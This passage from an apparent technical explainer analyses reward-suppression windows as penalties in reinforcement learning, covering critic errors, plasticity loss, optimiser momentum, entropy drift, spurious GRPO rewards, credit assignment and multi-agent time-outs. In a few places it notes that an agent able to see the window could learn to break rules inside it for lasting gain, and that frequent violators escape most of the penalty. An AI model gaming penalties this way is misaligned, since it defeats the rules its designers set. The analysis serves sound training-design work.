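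Suppression could produce such errors because the critic's predictions fall fastest in the situations the agent visits most. Suppose action A leads to a familiar situation, where the prediction has fallen to 0.1, and action B leads to a rare one, where it is still 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, B's advantage is 0.81 higher than A's. This difference steers the agent towards unfamiliar situations until the critic has lowered its predictions there too. A floor adds 0.1 to both advantages, so the difference doesn't change.

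Kumar and colleagues found a severe error of this kind in one of their bidding agents. Bids below 5 lost the auction and bids above 5 won it. For a point shortly before the agent's reward collapsed, they estimated the true value of each possible bid in one situation with two decisions left. The value was about 10 just below the threshold and about 15 just above it, so the agent should have bid to win. The critic's predictions implied values of about 0 just below the threshold and −5 just above it, which pushed the agent towards losing bids.

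Limiting the size of updates and using a smoother output function did not fully solve the problem, as five of nine actor-critic runs still rose to a substantial reward and then collapsed to almost nothing. None of the 18 runs with the same measures collapsed under REINFORCE, which uses observed returns instead of the critic's predictions about the next situation. The small number of runs and the single task, an auction, limit how far this generalises. The auction also differs from a suppression window because the agent could have escaped zero reward by bidding more, and its reward would never have returned otherwise.

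### Long periods without reward

A critic that predicts zero for 15 rounds can learn to predict 1 again in about 20 more. After much longer periods of predicting zero, the network behind it may become worse at learning anything new. Researchers call this loss of plasticity, or capacity loss when they measure how well a network can fit new targets.

The last hidden layer of a critic network turns each situation into a list of numbers called features, and the prediction is a weighted sum of them. If the reward is always zero, the network can reduce its error by shrinking the features of every situation towards zero. This leaves little information for telling situations apart when reward returns.

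Lyle, Rowland and Dabney (2022), in *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning*, looked for this effect in agents that learned to play Atari games. They trained several agents for 200 million frames and saved a copy of each network every 10 million frames. For each copy, they used 5,000 game states to estimate the feature rank, which is roughly the number of independent ways in which the network's features vary across situations. Feature rank was higher in Pong, where points are frequent, than in Montezuma's Revenge, where a player must complete a long sequence of moves before scoring. In the sparse-reward games it tended to fall during training, and in some agents it collapsed.

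Double DQN, a standard agent, had earned no reward at any point in Montezuma's Revenge. When trained with a penalty that kept ten extra outputs of the network close to scaled copies of their initial values, it began to score, even though its simple exploration rule was unchanged. Late in training, it overtook Rainbow, a more sophisticated agent. This suggests that the earlier failure was not only due to difficulty finding the reward. The doctoral thesis *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) describes the underlying problem as a network that "overfits" to predicting the zero function.

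Zero reward may not account for all of the lost capacity to learn. In a wider comparison of 57 games, Lyle and colleagues found that Rainbow's feature rank declined in most of them after the first 10 million frames, including games with frequent rewards. They also trained networks to fit 30 artificial targets in succession for 1,000 images of handwritten digits. Small networks got worse at fitting each new target, but networks with around a million parameters got better. One agent playing a sparse-reward version of Pong recovered after its features collapsed and went on to solve the game.

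These agents learned the value of each action and had no separate policy, so the results apply most directly to the critic in an actor-critic method.

### Plasticity in policy-gradient agents

Moalla and colleagues also studied the policy network, in PPO agents trained on 100 million Atari frames. The policy's feature rank fell in five of the six games, and in three, performance collapsed and did not recover. After a collapse, nearly all the units in the last hidden layer were inactive, and the policy gave the same almost uniform action probabilities in every situation. PPO's limit on policy changes did not prevent the collapses, because when the features of different situations become similar, an update for one situation also changes the policy in the others.

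In most of the games, the critic's feature rank fell after performance had declined and rewards had become rarer, so scarce reward was partly a result of the collapse. But in Gravitar, the only game chosen for its sparse rewards, the critic's feature rank collapsed before the policy's.

The damage can spread from critic to policy if the two share layers. Sharing improved the features in Phoenix, where rewards are frequent, but was seriously harmful in Gravitar. To check that reward frequency was responsible, Moalla and colleagues hid each reward in Phoenix with a probability of 90%, and sharing became harmful. Of these experiments, this is the closest to reward suppression, although rewards were hidden throughout training and the remaining ones still depended on what the agent did.

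Changes in the task can reduce plasticity even when reward is not scarce. In *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Juliani and Ash (2024) trained PPO agents to collect jewels over ten phases, each with a new set of 100 small mazes. In the later phases, agents that kept their old weights did worse than agents trained from scratch, even though all the mazes came from the same distribution. Larger weights and more dead units (units whose output is stuck at zero) were associated with a greater loss of performance.

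A suppression window changes the task twice, when it opens and when it closes. It changes only the reward, whereas Juliani and Ash changed what the agent saw, but their comparison of remedies is still useful to designers who plan many windows. Continually pulling the weights back towards their initial values helped consistently, as did regularly shrinking the weights and adding a little noise. Resetting only the final layer failed in all three kinds of change they tested, and a method called plasticity injection did worse than no remedy.

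Other remedies target individual units. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) traces these to Sokar and colleagues, who found in 2023 that more and more units become dormant during reinforcement learning and proposed resetting them during training. Juliani and Ash also tested this method and found that it helped less than the other effective methods.

Researchers still disagree about the cause of plasticity loss. *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Grieco, D'Elia et al., 2026) notes that many proposed causes have known counterexamples. Its explanation concerns PPO agents with continuous actions, such as robots that choose how hard to turn a joint. These agents draw each action from a bell curve, which usually narrows as they learn. Grieco and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, the gradients grow without limit as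 the curve's standard deviation shrinks to zero. The curvature of the training objective grows even faster, roughly fourfold each time the standard deviation halves, which makes a fixed learning rate increasingly unstable.

If this explanation is right, a suppression window should do little direct harm in such agents. Under a flat reward, the updates to every policy parameter, including the standard deviation, cancel out on average, so they do not tend to narrow the curve.

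The timing of a window may also matter. In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) trained agents on three simulated control tasks with varying amounts of noise and found that plasticity loss was most pronounced early in training. In the hardest noisy settings, however, unstable value learning did more damage than gradual plasticity loss. This fits the auction experiments, where the critic's errors were the more immediate problem.

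### How a 15-round window compares

Lyle and colleagues first measured feature rank after 10 million frames. In Liu's experiments, by contrast, a round is one exchange between two agents, so the window covers 15 exchanges.

A designer might instead count the window in training updates. The PPO agents of Moalla and colleagues collected 1,024 steps per batch, at three frames per step, so a full run had about 32,600 batches. A window of 15 batches would cover about 46,000 frames, or 0.05% of training, and a hundred such windows would cover just under 5%. In the auction experiments, which lasted 500 to 1,000 training epochs, a window of 15 epochs would cover 1.5% to 3% of a run.

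None of these experiments switched the reward off briefly and then restored it, so they can't rule out harm from a short window. But they give little reason to expect a single window of 15 rounds to cause lasting loss of plasticity. Suppressing reward for millions of steps, or for a large share of training, is much more concerning. Frequent windows fall somewhere in between, since each also makes the critic learn a new target and then unlearn it.

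The concern is smaller for learners without a critic network. In GRPO, a group with equal scores produces no reward-driven update, so the network never trains towards a constant target. When REINFORCE uses a running average as its baseline, the baseline is a single number and has no learned features to lose.

### Whether a constant floor would protect the network

A target of 0.1 in every situation is as easy to fit as a target of 0. The network can ignore its inputs in both cases. A mathematical model in the appendix to the paper by Lyle and colleagues makes it possible to compare them exactly. It treats the features as a table Φ with one row per situation, trained by a very large number of prediction outputs with fixed random weights. In one version of the model, the features change over time according to

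dΦ/dt = −(I − γP)Φ + Rεᵀ

P contains the probabilities of moving from one situation to another, I is the identity matrix, R lists the expected reward in each situation, and ε is a random vector.

Lyle and colleagues worked out the case of zero reward, in which every row of Φ shrinks to zero. Their general solution also covers a constant reward c. Since the probabilities in each row of P sum to 1, a constant reward adds the same vector to every row at any given time. In the long run, every row approaches

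c / (1 − γ) × ε

With c = 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.99, that is 10ε for every situation. The features no longer vanish, but they become identical, so in the long run the feature rank is 1 instead of 0. Because the floor adds the same amount to every row, the difference between any two rows is exactly what it would be with zero reward, so the floor doesn't slow the loss of distinctions between situations.

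The model leaves out much of what happens in a real network, as Lyle and colleagues acknowledge, and one omitted effect might favour the floor. Many networks use units that output zero whenever their input is negative. If training pushes features close to zero, these units can get stuck at zero and stop learning. A target of 0.1 might keep some of them active. But most networks have a bias, a constant added to the output whatever the input. The bias can supply the 0.1 by itself, so the features could still shrink.

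Varied targets better protect the network's capacity to learn. In Montezuma's Revenge, Lyle and colleagues gave one agent the extra task of predicting random signals, which raised its feature rank and its score. The same task can interfere with learning in games where rewards are frequent.

The unsuppressed reward still varies during a suppression window, so the designer can keep using it as the critic's target. The critic's learning task is then the same inside the window as outside, and the window creates no pressure to discard the network's features. To also avoid an advantage of −1 throughout the window, the designer can give the network two outputs. One predicts the unsuppressed reward and is used only to train the features. The other receives the window flag, predicts the reward the agent actually gets, and supplies the baseline.

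## What moves the policy when reward is silent

A flat reward gives the policy no direction, but training can still change it. An entropy bonus or a KL penalty still contributes to the gradient, individual updates move the policy at random, and the optimiser continues for a while in the direction it was following before the window. These effects are usually small over 15 updates, but a reward floor does not prevent any of them.

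Without any of these forces, the policy stays where it is. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) confirmed this in *Spurious Rewards*, where they used GRPO without an entropy bonus or a KL penalty to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model specialised in mathematics. In one run they gave every response a reward of zero, and the model did not change. It showed neither the drift nor the forgetting that Liu expects from a complete loss of reward. A constant reward of 0.1 would have given the same result in GRPO.

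### Entropy bonuses and KL penalties

An entropy bonus pulls the two-action agent towards an even split, but slowly. Let z be the logit difference, which is 2.197 when the agent chooses A with probability 0.9. With plain gradient steps, the bonus changes z at each step by

−2αc · z · π(A) · π(B)

where α is the learning rate and c is the coefficient that sets the strength of the bonus. With α at 0.1 and c at 0.01, z falls by about 0.0004 per step. A window of 15 steps lowers the probability of A by only 0.05 percentage points, and it would take about 1,900 steps to bring it down to 0.8.

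The normal reward pushes z the other way by 0.018 per step on average, so one ordinary step more than undoes the bonus's effect over 15 silent steps. The two forces balance where z equals the reward difference divided by c. Under the normal reward, that is at 100, where the agent in practice always chooses A. If the designer multiplies the reward by 0.1, the balance moves to 10, and the agent still chooses B only about once in 22,000 steps. Under any constant reward, the balance is at 0, an even split. The size of the floor doesn't enter this calculation, so it affects neither where the policy settles nor how fast it gets there.

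An even split is mild for an agent with two actions, but a language model that split its probability evenly among tens of thousands of tokens would produce gibberish. A short window would not take the model anywhere near that point. Liu's training objective includes an entropy bonus, so this drift toward an even split occurs there with the floor in place.

A KL penalty works the same way but pulls the policy towards the reference copy. In the formula, the gap between the agent's logit difference and the reference's replaces z. If the reference chooses evenly, the penalty and the bonus have the same effect. Otherwise the penalty can undo earlier training. Suppose B is a forbidden action, and training has cut its probability from 0.4 to 0.1 since the designer froze the reference. During the window, a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 lowers z by about 0.0003 per step, so the forbidden action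 slowly becomes more likely again. A reference copied at the start of the window would instead hold the policy in place, because its pull would begin at zero and grow only if the policy moved.

Weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each update, has a similar effect, and designers may forget it because it is set in the optimiser. With a coefficient of 0.01 and the same learning rate, it would reduce z by 0.1% per step, or about 0.002, which is five times the effect of the entropy bonus in this toy agent. In a neural network, shrinking the weights changes the probabilities less predictably.

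### Committing and second-guessing

Sampling noise has no preferred direction, but its effect on the policy depends on the sign of the advantage. If every advantage is positive, each action the agent takes becomes more likely, so the agent tends to repeat it. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) call this committal behaviour in *Beyond variance reduction*. If every advantage is negative, each action becomes less likely after the agent takes it, so the agent keeps turning to alternatives, which they call non-committal behaviour.

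Their main experiments used the natural policy gradient, which, for a softmax policy, divides each update by the probability of the action drawn, so rare actions cause very large updates. The task was a bandit, in which the agent repeatedly picks one of three options with fixed rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0. The agent began by choosing the worst option about 88% of the time.

Chung and colleagues compared two baselines to separate the effect of the baseline's level from its effect on noise. One was 0.5 above the baseline that minimises noise and the other was 0.5 below it, so both produced equally noisy gradients. They plotted 15 runs for each.

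- With the lower baseline, the policy quickly settled on a single option, and in some runs that was the one paying 0.7.
- With the higher baseline, every run reached the best option, though sometimes more slowly.
- With the noise-minimising baseline itself, some runs still settled on the wrong option.

The agent's average reward, which is the usual baseline, also led every run to the best option.

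A simpler experiment by Chung and colleagues comes closer to a reward floor. Two options gave rewards of 1 and 0, and the baseline was −1, which is equivalent to adding a floor of 1 to every reward and using no baseline. They made 100 runs of 200 steps at each of three learning rates. The floor caused the agent to settle on the worse option in 5%, 14% and 22% of runs, increasing with the learning rate, even though the better option always gave more reward. Any fixed baseline between 0 and 1 would have made every update favour the better option.

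Mei, Chung and colleagues (2023), in *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization*, explain how an agent can get stuck permanently. When every reward is positive and there is no baseline, repeatedly drawing an inferior action shrinks the probability of all the others exponentially fast. The probabilities of drawing another action then have a finite sum, even over infinitely many steps, so the agent may never draw one. When the baseline is the average reward, an action's probability falls no faster than 1/t, where t is the number of steps. These probabilities have an infinite sum, so the agent keeps trying every action, and with a suitable learning rate it reaches the best one with probability 1. The noise in the updates is unbounded with or without the baseline, so Mei and colleagues conclude that the baseline helps by making the updates less aggressive.

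The condition that every reward is above zero matters for a suppression window because a positive reward floor satisfies it, while zero reward does not. All actions are equally good during the window, but an agent that commits to one at random may be left with a poor one when the window ends.

This danger is much smaller with the plain policy gradient used in the running example. Its updates don't grow without limit as an action becomes rare, and Chung and colleagues proved a favourable convergence result for it on the two-option task. With a floor of 0.1 and no baseline, even 15 draws of A in a row would raise A's probability by only about 0.3 percentage points.

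The policy moves more when the critic is slow. If the baseline stays at 0.9 while the reward is zero, each update makes the action just drawn less likely. In about one window in six, the agent draws A all 15 times, and the probability of A falls from 0.900 to 0.869. With the floor it would fall to 0.873. A single draw of B at the start would instead make A more likely. The next table gives the typical size (one standard deviation) of the change in A's probability over the whole window. In the middle row, the critic moves a fifth of the way to the suppressed reward in each round.

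| Baseline during the window | Zero reward | Floor of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.2 percentage points |
| Critic that learns from the suppressed reward | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Fixed at 0.9 | 1.9 | 1.7 |

For these small steps, the size of the movement depends mainly on how far the advantage is from zero and hardly at all on its sign. The sign matters over long periods and with aggressive updates. It can also switch when the window closes, if the critic has learned to predict no reward. The agent is then most committed to its choices just as some actions become better than others again.

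### Momentum and Adam

Most training systems don't apply each gradient directly. With momentum, the optimiser keeps a decaying sum of past gradients and moves the parameters along that sum:

m ← 0.9m + g,  θ ← θ + αm

Here g is the latest gradient. If g drops to zero, m shrinks by a tenth at each update, but the policy keeps moving. Its remaining movement is 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + …, or nine more steps of the old size. About seven of these come in the first 15 updates. If z had been rising by 0.018 per step, this movement would add another 0.16 and raise the probability of A from 0.900 to 0.914.

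Momentum may keep pushing the policy toward the behaviour the designer is trying to punish. Suppose A is a forbidden shortcut that earned a high reward until the designer detected it. Training had been strengthening A, and the first updates of the window continue to strengthen it. Subtracting reward whenever the policy chooses A would produce a gradient in the opposite direction. A flat reward, whether 0 or 0.1, produces no average gradient to oppose the momentum. If the training code skips the optimiser's step when all advantages are zero, the stored momentum remains and moves the policy when updates resume.

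Adam, the most common optimiser, keeps a similar average of gradients and a much slower average of their squares, called the second moment. It divides each parameter's step by the square root of the second moment, which keeps the step size close to the learning rate whether the gradients are large or small. The usual decay factors are 0.9 for the first average and 0.999 for the second.

Over 15 updates without reward, Adam's divisor falls by less than 1%, so Adam behaves much like ordinary momentum. Over 5,000 updates, the divisor falls to about 8% of its original value, and any small gradient that remains, such as the one from the entropy bonus, has about twelve times its former effect. In the running example without a baseline, the normal reward produces gradients with a typical size of 0.095 on each of the agent's two numbers, while the entropy bonus contributes 0.002. At first the bonus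 moves each number by about 2% of the learning rate per update. After 5,000 updates without reward, its small coefficient no longer keeps it weak. It then moves each number by 25% of the learning rate per update, and this would eventually approach 100%.

A floor has a small advantage in this one case. Without a baseline, it produces random gradients with a typical size of 0.03, which keep the second moment from decaying as far. After 5,000 updates, the entropy bonus therefore moves each number by about 6% of the learning rate instead of 25%. However, the random gradients also move the policy. With a fixed baseline of 0.9, zero reward already produces larger random gradients than the floor does, so the advantage disappears.

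The end of a long silence causes a different problem. Ellis, Jackson and colleagues (2024), in *Adam on Local Time*, worked out what Adam does when gradients suddenly become much larger. If the earlier gradients were negligible and the new one is constant, their formula for the n-th update reduces to

step size ÷ learning rate = (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / √(1 − 0.999ⁿ)

The first step is 3.2 times the learning rate. The steps grow to about 6.6 times the learning rate by the 12th update and are still 3.2 times the learning rate at the 100th. They are this large because the second moment catches up far more slowly than the first.

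The size of this effect depends on how long the reward is silent. If the old gradient returns after only 15 zero gradients, the first step is about 0.3 times the learning rate, because the momentum has faded but the second moment has not. After 5,000 zero gradients, the first step is about 1.1 times the learning rate and later steps reach 5.4 times.

As a remedy, Ellis and colleagues propose resetting Adam's step counter whenever the training objective changes, while keeping both averages. Adam uses the counter to correct for averages that have only just started from zero, and resetting it applies the same correction again. In a set of ten Atari games, DQN agents trained this way reached 65.7% of human performance, compared with 28.8% for ordinary Adam and 23.5% when the reset also erased the averages. PPO agents improved as well.

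*Resetting the Optimizer in Deep RL* (2023) reached a different conclusion about erasing the averages. It found that the Rainbow agent did best when both were reset to zero. Erasing only the second moment helped considerably, but erasing only the first did not. Ellis and colleagues suggest that the disagreement may come from their different choice of games and their separate tuning of each method. Neither group switched a reward off and on again, but a stale second moment is the most likely source of trouble after a very long window.

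### Random rewards in language models

If the rewards in a GRPO group differ for reasons unrelated to the responses, the policy changes even though it has nothing to learn. Suppression can cause such differences by accident. If a suppression window opens when some attempts at a task have finished and others are still running, the finished attempts earn the normal reward and the rest earn zero, so GRPO reinforces some responses for finishing early.

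Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a coin flip deciding whether each response earned 1 or 0. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points from 49.4%, compared with a gain of 29.1 points from rewarding correct answers. When they changed the probability of a reward to 0.7, 0.3 or even 0.001, accuracy eventually rose by 15 to 20 points.

The run at 0.001 is the most informative about suppression. With 16 responses per problem, about 98% of its groups contained no reward, but when one response in a group received a 1, GRPO's normalisation gave it an advantage of about 3.9. The policy changed a great deal even though the average reward was a hundredth of Liu's floor, whereas it didn't change in the run where the reward was exactly zero. Differences in reward between responses moved the policy, even though they were rare and meaningless.

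Researchers disagree about why random rewards raised accuracy. The dispute concerns which way a policy drifts when its updates contain no information about good behaviour.

Shao and colleagues point to clipping, a limit on policy updates that GRPO takes from PPO. With the usual limit of 0.2, training can raise a token's probability by at most a fifth on one batch of responses. A token with a probability of 0.02 reaches its limit at 0.024, but clipping never stops a token at 0.85 from rising, because its limit would be 1.02 and a probability cannot exceed 1. Random updates cancel on average without clipping, but with it they tend to favour whatever the model already does often. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often wrote Python code in its reasoning, and its answers were more accurate when it did, although it could not run the code. Shao and colleagues report that spurious rewards raised the share of responses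 containing code from 65% to more than 90%. Llama and OLMo models had no equally useful behaviour to amplify, and random rewards did little for them or made them worse.

To test the explanation, they disabled clipping in three ways. The gains disappeared on average, though some runs still improved sharply. Two of the three methods also reduced the number of updates by a factor of eight, so those runs do not isolate the effect of clipping.

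Chen, Li and colleagues (December 2025) challenged this account in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. In their runs with the same model, clipping affected no more than 0.2% of tokens. They calculated that the unclipped part of the update was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. Their runs without clipping often improved, while some with clipping got worse.

The figure of 17 is weaker evidence against the clipping explanation than it appears, because it compares only typical sizes. The unclipped part has a random sign and largely cancels over many updates, while a bias accumulates. The total effect of a steady push of size 1 matches that of random steps of size 17 after about 17², or 289, updates. Shao and colleagues trained for 300 steps with eight updates each, so they passed that point early. This isn't enough to support the clipping explanation, because the correction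 is probably not perfectly steady and 17 is only a lower limit. The runs that improved without clipping are stronger evidence against it.

Chen and colleagues find that clipping affects the direction of drift. Under random rewards, the model's entropy fell steadily with clipping, meaning that its choices became more predictable, and rose without it. In their theory, the result without clipping depends on the starting policy. For two actions, unclipped noise lowers entropy on average if the likelier action has a probability below 0.824, and raises it above that point. In the running example, the probability is 0.9. Entropy falls by about 0.09 if noise raises z by 0.5, but rises by about 0.11 if noise lowers z by 0.5, so equal movements in both directions leave the agent slightly more random on average.

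Chen and colleagues propose that random rewards improve accuracy in strong models because few of these models' responses are wrong, which leaves fewer errors to reinforce. A stronger Llama variant supports this explanation, with accuracy rising from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps of unclipped training. Its gradients then exploded at around step 150 and its accuracy collapsed. Qwen2.5-Math-7B made no meaningful progress when they trained it on harder problems. Shao and colleagues had already objected to explanations of this kind on the grounds that GRPO penalises as much as it rewards, so if most of the rewarded responses are correct, most of the penalised ones are too.

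Others suspect that the model had seen the test problems in training. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that random rewards help Qwen retrieve memorised answers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) recounts that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, while a Llama model managed 3.8%. The gains from random rewards also largely vanished on problems from a 2025 competition held after the model's release.

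The most recent experiments suggest that none of these explanations is complete. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) used newly generated arithmetic problems, which a model could not have memorised. They took two versions of one OLMo model, one from the end of its main training phase and one after 5 billion more tokens of specialised data. Both trained on the same stored responses with the same random rewards, in 16 runs of 500 updates.

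| Source of the responses | Average gain, earlier version | Average gain, later version |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | 0.6 percentage points | 4.5 |
| Later version | 2.9 | 13.7 |

Both versions earned rewards by chance for the same number of wrong answers, so the accuracy of the responses can't explain why the later version gained more. The effect of the same noise depended on some property of the model itself. In its best run, the later version went from 13.5% to 80.0%.

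The prompt also mattered. Mao and colleagues trained a slightly later version on prompts with random tokens in place of the questions. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23% in all 32 runs.

Random updates can therefore harm or help a model. Across 12 versions of the model from the later training phase, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 percentage points to a gain of 26.8. A designer could not have predicted the result from the reward. All these experiments ran for hundreds of updates or more, whereas 15 updates would be about two of Shao and colleagues' training steps. A short window that gives meaningless rewards to some attempts in a group should have a much smaller effect, but the effects of many such windows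 could add up.

### Whether a floor prevents drift

The table below lists the forces and how fast each one moves the policy in the running example. The speeds assume plain gradient steps with a learning rate of 0.1, except where Adam is specified.

| Force | Direction | Time scale | Effect of paying 0.1 instead of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy bonus | Even split between actions | About 1,900 steps to go from 0.9 to 0.8 | None |
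| KL penalty | Reference copy | Similar to the entropy bonus | None |
| Sampling noise, no baseline | Random, committal | 0.2 percentage points in 15 steps with the floor | Creates the noise |
| Sampling noise, baseline fixed at 0.9 | Random, non-committal | 1.9 percentage points in 15 steps at zero reward | Reduces it by about a ninth |
| Momentum | Same as before the window | Nine steps' worth, mostly within 15 updates | None on average |
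| Adam's second moment | Magnifies the other forces | Under 1% in 15 updates, twelvefold in 5,000 | Limits the magnification if there is no baseline |
| Meaningless differences within a GRPO group | Often towards existing habits, but disputed | Tens to hundreds of training steps | None if the whole group gets the same reward |

Liu's design has an entropy bonus and a critic that trains on the original reward. The floor leaves the first source of drift unchanged and makes the random movement about a ninth smaller. A floor of 0.2 would reduce that movement by two ninths. A floor equal to the baseline of 0.9 would remove it, but the agent would then earn its usual average reward, so there would be no penalty. Pausing the policy's updates stops every kind of drift in the table while the window lasts, and it works equally well at a reward of zero.

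## Which behaviour bears the penalty

The reward inside a suppression window is the same whatever the agent does, so the agent can learn from the window only about the violation that opened it. It can learn even that only if the rewards lost during the window count towards the return of the violating action, which they don't in some training set-ups.

### The cost of fifteen lost rounds

Suppose an agent breaks a rule, keeps its reward for that round, and then loses a reward of 1 in each of the next 15 rounds. If all these rounds belong to one episode, the return of the violating action falls by

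γ + γ² + … + γ¹⁵ = γ(1 − γ¹⁵) / (1 − γ)

| How the algorithm treats the rounds | Loss charged to the violation, zero reward | Same, floor of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| One episode, discount factor 0.99 | 13.9 | 12.5 |
| One episode, discount factor 0.9 | 7.1 | 6.4 |
| Each round is its own episode | 0 | 0 |

With a discount factor of 0.9, the last of the 15 lost rewards counts for only 0.21. Doubling the window to 30 rounds would raise the loss from 7.1 to 8.6, and an endless window would raise it only to 9. With a discount factor of 0.99, doubling the window would raise the loss from 13.9 to 25.8.

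A high discount factor also assigns more of the loss to harmless actions that came before the violation. If the discount factor is 0.99, an action taken ten rounds earlier is assigned 90% as much of the loss as the violation, compared with 35% if it is 0.9. This evens out over many episodes, because the agent also takes those earlier actions when no violation follows, but the agent needs more experience to distinguish them from the violation.

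In the last row of the table, the violation bears none of the lost reward. If a violation earns 1.5 and compliance earns 1, the violating round still ends with the full 1.5, so training makes the violation more likely. Whatever the agent does next then earns zero. An agent that complies nine times in ten performs, on average, 13.5 compliant acts and 1.5 further violations during the window. If the critic still predicts the normal reward, all of these acts get a large negative advantage.

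These updates cancel on average, so they don't teach the agent to avoid either compliance or violations. Outside the window, the average update still favours the violation by 0.5 per round. The agent therefore still learns to break the rule, only more slowly, because suppression makes part of its experience uninformative. If the designer also withheld the reward for the violating round itself, the violation would lose at least that reward, but this would be a direct penalty on the violation.

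The end of an episode can reduce the loss in the same way. With a discount factor of 0.99, a violation with five rounds left reduces the return by 4.9 instead of 13.9, and one in the last round doesn't reduce it at all. Carrying the rest of the window over into the next episode doesn't increase the loss, because the next episode's rewards are not part of the violation's return.

If an episode ends only because of a time limit, the algorithm can add the critic's prediction for the final situation to the return, which is called bootstrapping. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017), a Q-learning agent (one that learns the value of each action) in a small grid world did not learn the best long-run policy when the algorithm treated the time limit as a real ending. *Learning to Locomote* reports significant improvements from bootstrapping at time limits, especially for two simulated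 walkers that often reached them. For a suppression window, bootstrapping restores the missing part of the loss only if the critic's input indicates that the window is still open.

### Agents that violate often

The figure of 13.9 holds for an agent that would otherwise have complied. A frequent violator would soon have triggered another window anyway, so one more violation reduces its return by less. The next table compares the return after violating with the return after complying, assuming that both actions earn 1 and that violations inside a window have no further effect.

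| Share of normal rounds in which the agent violates | Cost of one violation, discount factor 0.99 | Cost, discount factor 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Almost never | 13.9 | 7.1 |
| 1% | 12.2 | 6.7 |
| 10% | 5.8 | 4.2 |
| 50% | 1.7 | 1.6 |

Suppression is therefore weakest against the agents that break the rule most often. An agent that always breaks the rule has no compliant rounds to compare with, so it can't learn that complying would have brought more reward. Chane-Sane and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason why their walking robot learned nothing when any violation ended all future reward. At the start of training, the robot was always violating at least one of its constraints.

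They avoided the problem by starting with mild penalties for most constraints and raising them during training. Another option is to start with a policy that already complies some of the time. A longer window would do little to a policy that constantly violates constraints, because it has almost no rounds of normal reward to lose.

### Whether the learner can see the window

If the algorithm sums the rewards it actually observed, as REINFORCE does, the lost rewards lower the violation's return even if nothing marks the window. With the one-step temporal-difference advantage, the critic's prediction for the next situation replaces the later rewards. The violation is then penalised only if the critic predicts less reward after it than after compliance. If the next situation looks the same in both cases, the critic predicts the same reward for both, and the violation receives no penalty.

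Many PPO systems fall in between. They use generalised advantage estimation, which adds up the critic's prediction errors at later steps and weights the error k steps ahead by (γλ)ᵏ, where λ is between 0 and 1. Chane-Sane and colleagues set λ to 0.95 and γ to 0.99. With these settings and a critic that gets no information about the window, 15 lost rewards of 1 would penalise the violation by 9.5 instead of 13.9. Adding the window flag and round counter described earlier would restore the full 13.9 on average, once the critic had trained on enough windows to predict the lost reward.

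If the policy also receives the flag as input, the agent can learn to behave differently inside the window. Further violations there bring no added penalty unless they extend the window. An agent that can gain something lasting by breaking the rule, such as a resource to sell after the window closes, would do best to break it during the window. Giving the flag only to the critic avoids teaching the agent this distinction.

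### Reward that is worth losing

Suppressing reward punishes a violation only when the normal reward is positive, so designers who use this method often add a constant to the reward. *SoloParkour* (2024), a follow-up to the robot work of Chane-Sane and colleagues, adds 0.5 at every step and replaces any total that is still negative with zero. Suppressing the reward after a violation can then never increase it, but differences between negative totals are lost, since −0.2 and −2 both become 0.

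A constant like this has the opposite effect to Liu's reward floor. An extra 0.5 per round, given outside the window and withheld inside it, raises the reward lost to a violation from 13.9 to 20.8. A floor of 0.1 given inside the window lowers the loss to 12.5. The constant also depends on the agent's behaviour, like the walker's bonus for staying upright.

*Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* gives an exact formula for the effect in agents whose future reward shrinks after each constraint violation. Adding a constant κ to every reward adds κ times the probability of survival to the agent's normalised objective, where "survival" means that the reward stream has not ended by a randomly chosen time. The paper's main test is a simulated human body with 90 muscles, whose reward is 1 minus the effort it uses. The 1 would make no difference in an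 ordinary task of fixed length, but here it gives the agent a reason to stay within its limits on speed, joint torque and force on the ground. The resulting gait was about as realistic as that of a specialised method, matching human measurements over 62.9% of the gait cycle compared with 64.6% for the specialised method. The agent reached its best score after 21 million training steps, while the specialised method took 90 million.

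### Time-outs in games with several agents

A time-out builds the loss of reward into the environment, so the penalty reaches the agent through its ordinary reward. In the commons game of Perolat and colleagues, an agent hit by the time-out beam also receives a special observation while it is out of play. The agent can therefore detect the time-out, and it takes no compliant actions during that period to which the lost reward could be partly attributed.

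Later games use time-outs of other lengths. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) introduced a large collection of these games to test how agents behave in unfamiliar groups. The table shows how much reward an agent loses from each time-out, as a multiple of its average reward per step, using that collection's discount factor of 0.99.

| Game | Trigger | Length | Cost |
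|---|---|---|---|
| Original commons game | Hit by the beam | 25 steps | 22 |
| Allelopathic Harvest | First hit | Frozen for 25 steps | 22 |
| Allelopathic Harvest | Second hit within 50 steps | Removed for 25 steps | 22, plus a fine of 10 points |
| Clean Up | Hit by the beam | 50 steps | 39 |
| "In the Matrix" games | Losing an encounter | Usually 200 steps | 86 |
| Territory | Hit by the beam | Rest of the episode | Up to 99 |

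Because of discounting, a 200-step time-out reduces a player's return by only 2.2 times as much as a 50-step one. Allelopathic Harvest, in which players plant and eat berries, also puts a visible mark on a player after the first hit. The mark fades after 50 steps without another hit. Until then, all players can see that the next hit will bring the fine, which equals the reward from five of the marked player's favourite berries.

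None of these games checks whether the target has done anything wrong. In the commons game, this determined what the agents learned. Apples grow back faster when there are more apples nearby, and a patch that the agents strip bare never recovers. Perolat and colleagues describe three phases of training:

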